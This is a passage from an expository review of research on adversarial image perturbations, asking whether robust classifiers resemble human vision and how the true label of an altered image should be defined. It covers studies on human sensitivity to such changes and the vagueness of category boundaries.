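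The study found that none of the four classifiers matched people's choices much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's scores, and that classifier then matched them 85.5–87.9% of the time. If one of the real classifiers had done that well, the other three would have averaged about 38%. Instead, the errors were spread almost evenly across the four. On every image where people agreed, one of two confident, robust classifiers was wrong by human standards, and each was about equally likely to be the wrong one.

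The 17 other classifiers are a fairer comparison, because nobody designed the images against them. They matched participants 14 percentage points less often than participants matched one another. Among the 17, the more robust classifiers didn't match participants measurably more often, though a weak relationship could easily go undetected in such a small group. The 67.3% figure also doesn't describe typical pictures, because the search had selected images that confuse classifiers of this kind.

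The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings a classifier closer to human judgment. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work by Golan and colleagues that made this comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When an ordinary network and a robust one labeled an image differently, people tended to agree with the robust network's label.

### What robust networks share with human vision

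Stronger evidence of a similarity comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs of animals to change a network's label, then showed each picture for a fifth of a second to people, who chose from nine categories such as dog, frog and crab. The largest changes in the main comparison had an L2 norm of 30, or about 20 grey levels per value if spread evenly.

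Changes designed against an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but those designed against a robust network moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph from that category, within the same size limit, had no such effect. The researchers had trained the network only against changes with a norm of up to 3, so its similarity to human vision extended to changes well beyond the size used in training.

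These results are compatible with the disagreements that Reznik and colleagues found. Even if a robust network's score for "frog" rises when a picture gains features that look frog-like to people, the network and people may have different thresholds for labelling the picture a frog. Similarly, two people can agree about which of two paint samples is redder but disagree about whether either is red. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found a difference of this kind themselves, since the change to a picture had to be about twice as large to shift people's answers as often as a robust network's.

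The two studies also searched for different things. One followed a single network's scores away from a photograph, while the other looked for images on which two networks disagree, which tends to expose the peculiarities of each. People may have similar peculiarities, as Reznik and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody can run such a search on an individual's visual system.

### Smaller changes that influence people

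In other experiments, anyone who takes time to look can still clearly see the original object in the altered picture. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed changes to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the images roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value changed by up to 32 grey levels. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 70 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned some of the changes upside down before adding them, which kept their strength but meant they no longer matched the picture. They found that the adversarial changes influenced people's choices.

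*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in an experiment with the same design and number of people, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial changes than with the upside-down ones. But people still made more errors with the adversarial changes when they had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs (13.5% compared with 8.9%), so some of the effect may come from changes that hide an important part of the animal.

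Three further experiments avoided this problem by using changes of 2 to 16 grey levels and no time limit. In one, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. The researchers had altered one version so that networks would classify it as a cat, and the other so that they would classify it as a truck. They asked people which version looked more like a cat in some rounds, and more like a truck in others. People chose the version altered towards the class they were asked about 55–57% of the time, where chance would be 50%. With changes of two grey levels, the figure was 52%, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers hadn't used to design the changes. Nearly 400 people took part, which is enough to make the 52% reliably above chance.

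These slight preferences between two odd options don't mean that people mislabel the pictures. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them one altered picture at a time and asked what it was, even when the alteration was as large as 16 grey levels. The experiments show that people have some sensitivity to such changes, but the results are consistent with people's labels being stable under them.

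Experiments that force a choice can also exaggerate what people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate a network's label for many kinds of adversarial image, including images that looked like static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour, and to the small number of labels. Agreement fell nearly to chance when those factors were controlled. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection, because people's choices between the same two pictures depended on which question they were asked.

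### What makes a label right

Whether an altered picture has fooled people depends on how the right answer is defined. Elsayed and colleagues point out that if human judgment defined it, no picture could fool people. They instead use the corrupted-instance definition, under which the right answer is the original picture's label. This is reasonable for a change of two grey levels, but not for a 3 that someone has redrawn as a clear 8.

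The animal pictures altered by up to 30 in L2 are harder to judge. People who answer "frog" for an altered photograph of a dog could be wrong, because the camera was pointing at a dog, or right, because the picture now shows a frog, as it would if someone had painted one over the photograph. A slower look can sometimes settle the matter, since a person who answers "cat" after 70 milliseconds and "dog" after a minute has made a mistake by their own standard. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference, but we can't infer from this what people would say after careful inspection.

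Some images have no settled class however long people look. A cat photograph can be turned into a dog photograph by changing one pixel value at a time by one grey level. No single change seems able to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of something else, but if none could, the dog photograph at the end would also show a cat. This is the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap. Philosophers disagree about whether words like "heap" have a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, or no sharp boundary at all. A classifier has a sharp boundary either way, because its label must change at some step. If that step lies among images on which careful people disagree, nobody can show that the boundary is in the wrong place.

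Adding an extra answer for unclear images doesn't remove the vagueness. Tramèr and colleagues allow the true label of an image to be ⊥ when it shows no recognisable digit, but there is also no sharp line between a very faint 3 and no digit. Their rule for deciding whether a label has changed also sets a sharp cutoff where none exists. If ten people label an image, seven votes for a new label count as a change and six don't, so a different threshold would give different success rates.

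One alternative is to compare a network's confidence with the share of people who choose each label. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo made pictures that combined two categories, such as frog and bird, aiming for half of the people to choose each. If a picture achieved this, a network that gave each label 50% would describe it better than one that gave "frog" 100%. Reznik and colleagues used a related measure, which compares how strongly networks and people favor one label over the other on a scale from −1 to 1. Their two convolutional classifiers scored only 0.10 and 0.15 on the images designed using them, and the scores of the two transformers weren't reliably different from zero.

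A classifier can also change its answer on unclear images without making a mistake, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest, but MNIST leaves little room for this. Half of the successful L0 alterations on MNIST changed 25 pixels or fewer. When two clear digits are 25 pixels apart, a classifier can be right and stable at both only if the budget is 12 pixels or less, because with a budget of 13 some images are within reach of both digits.
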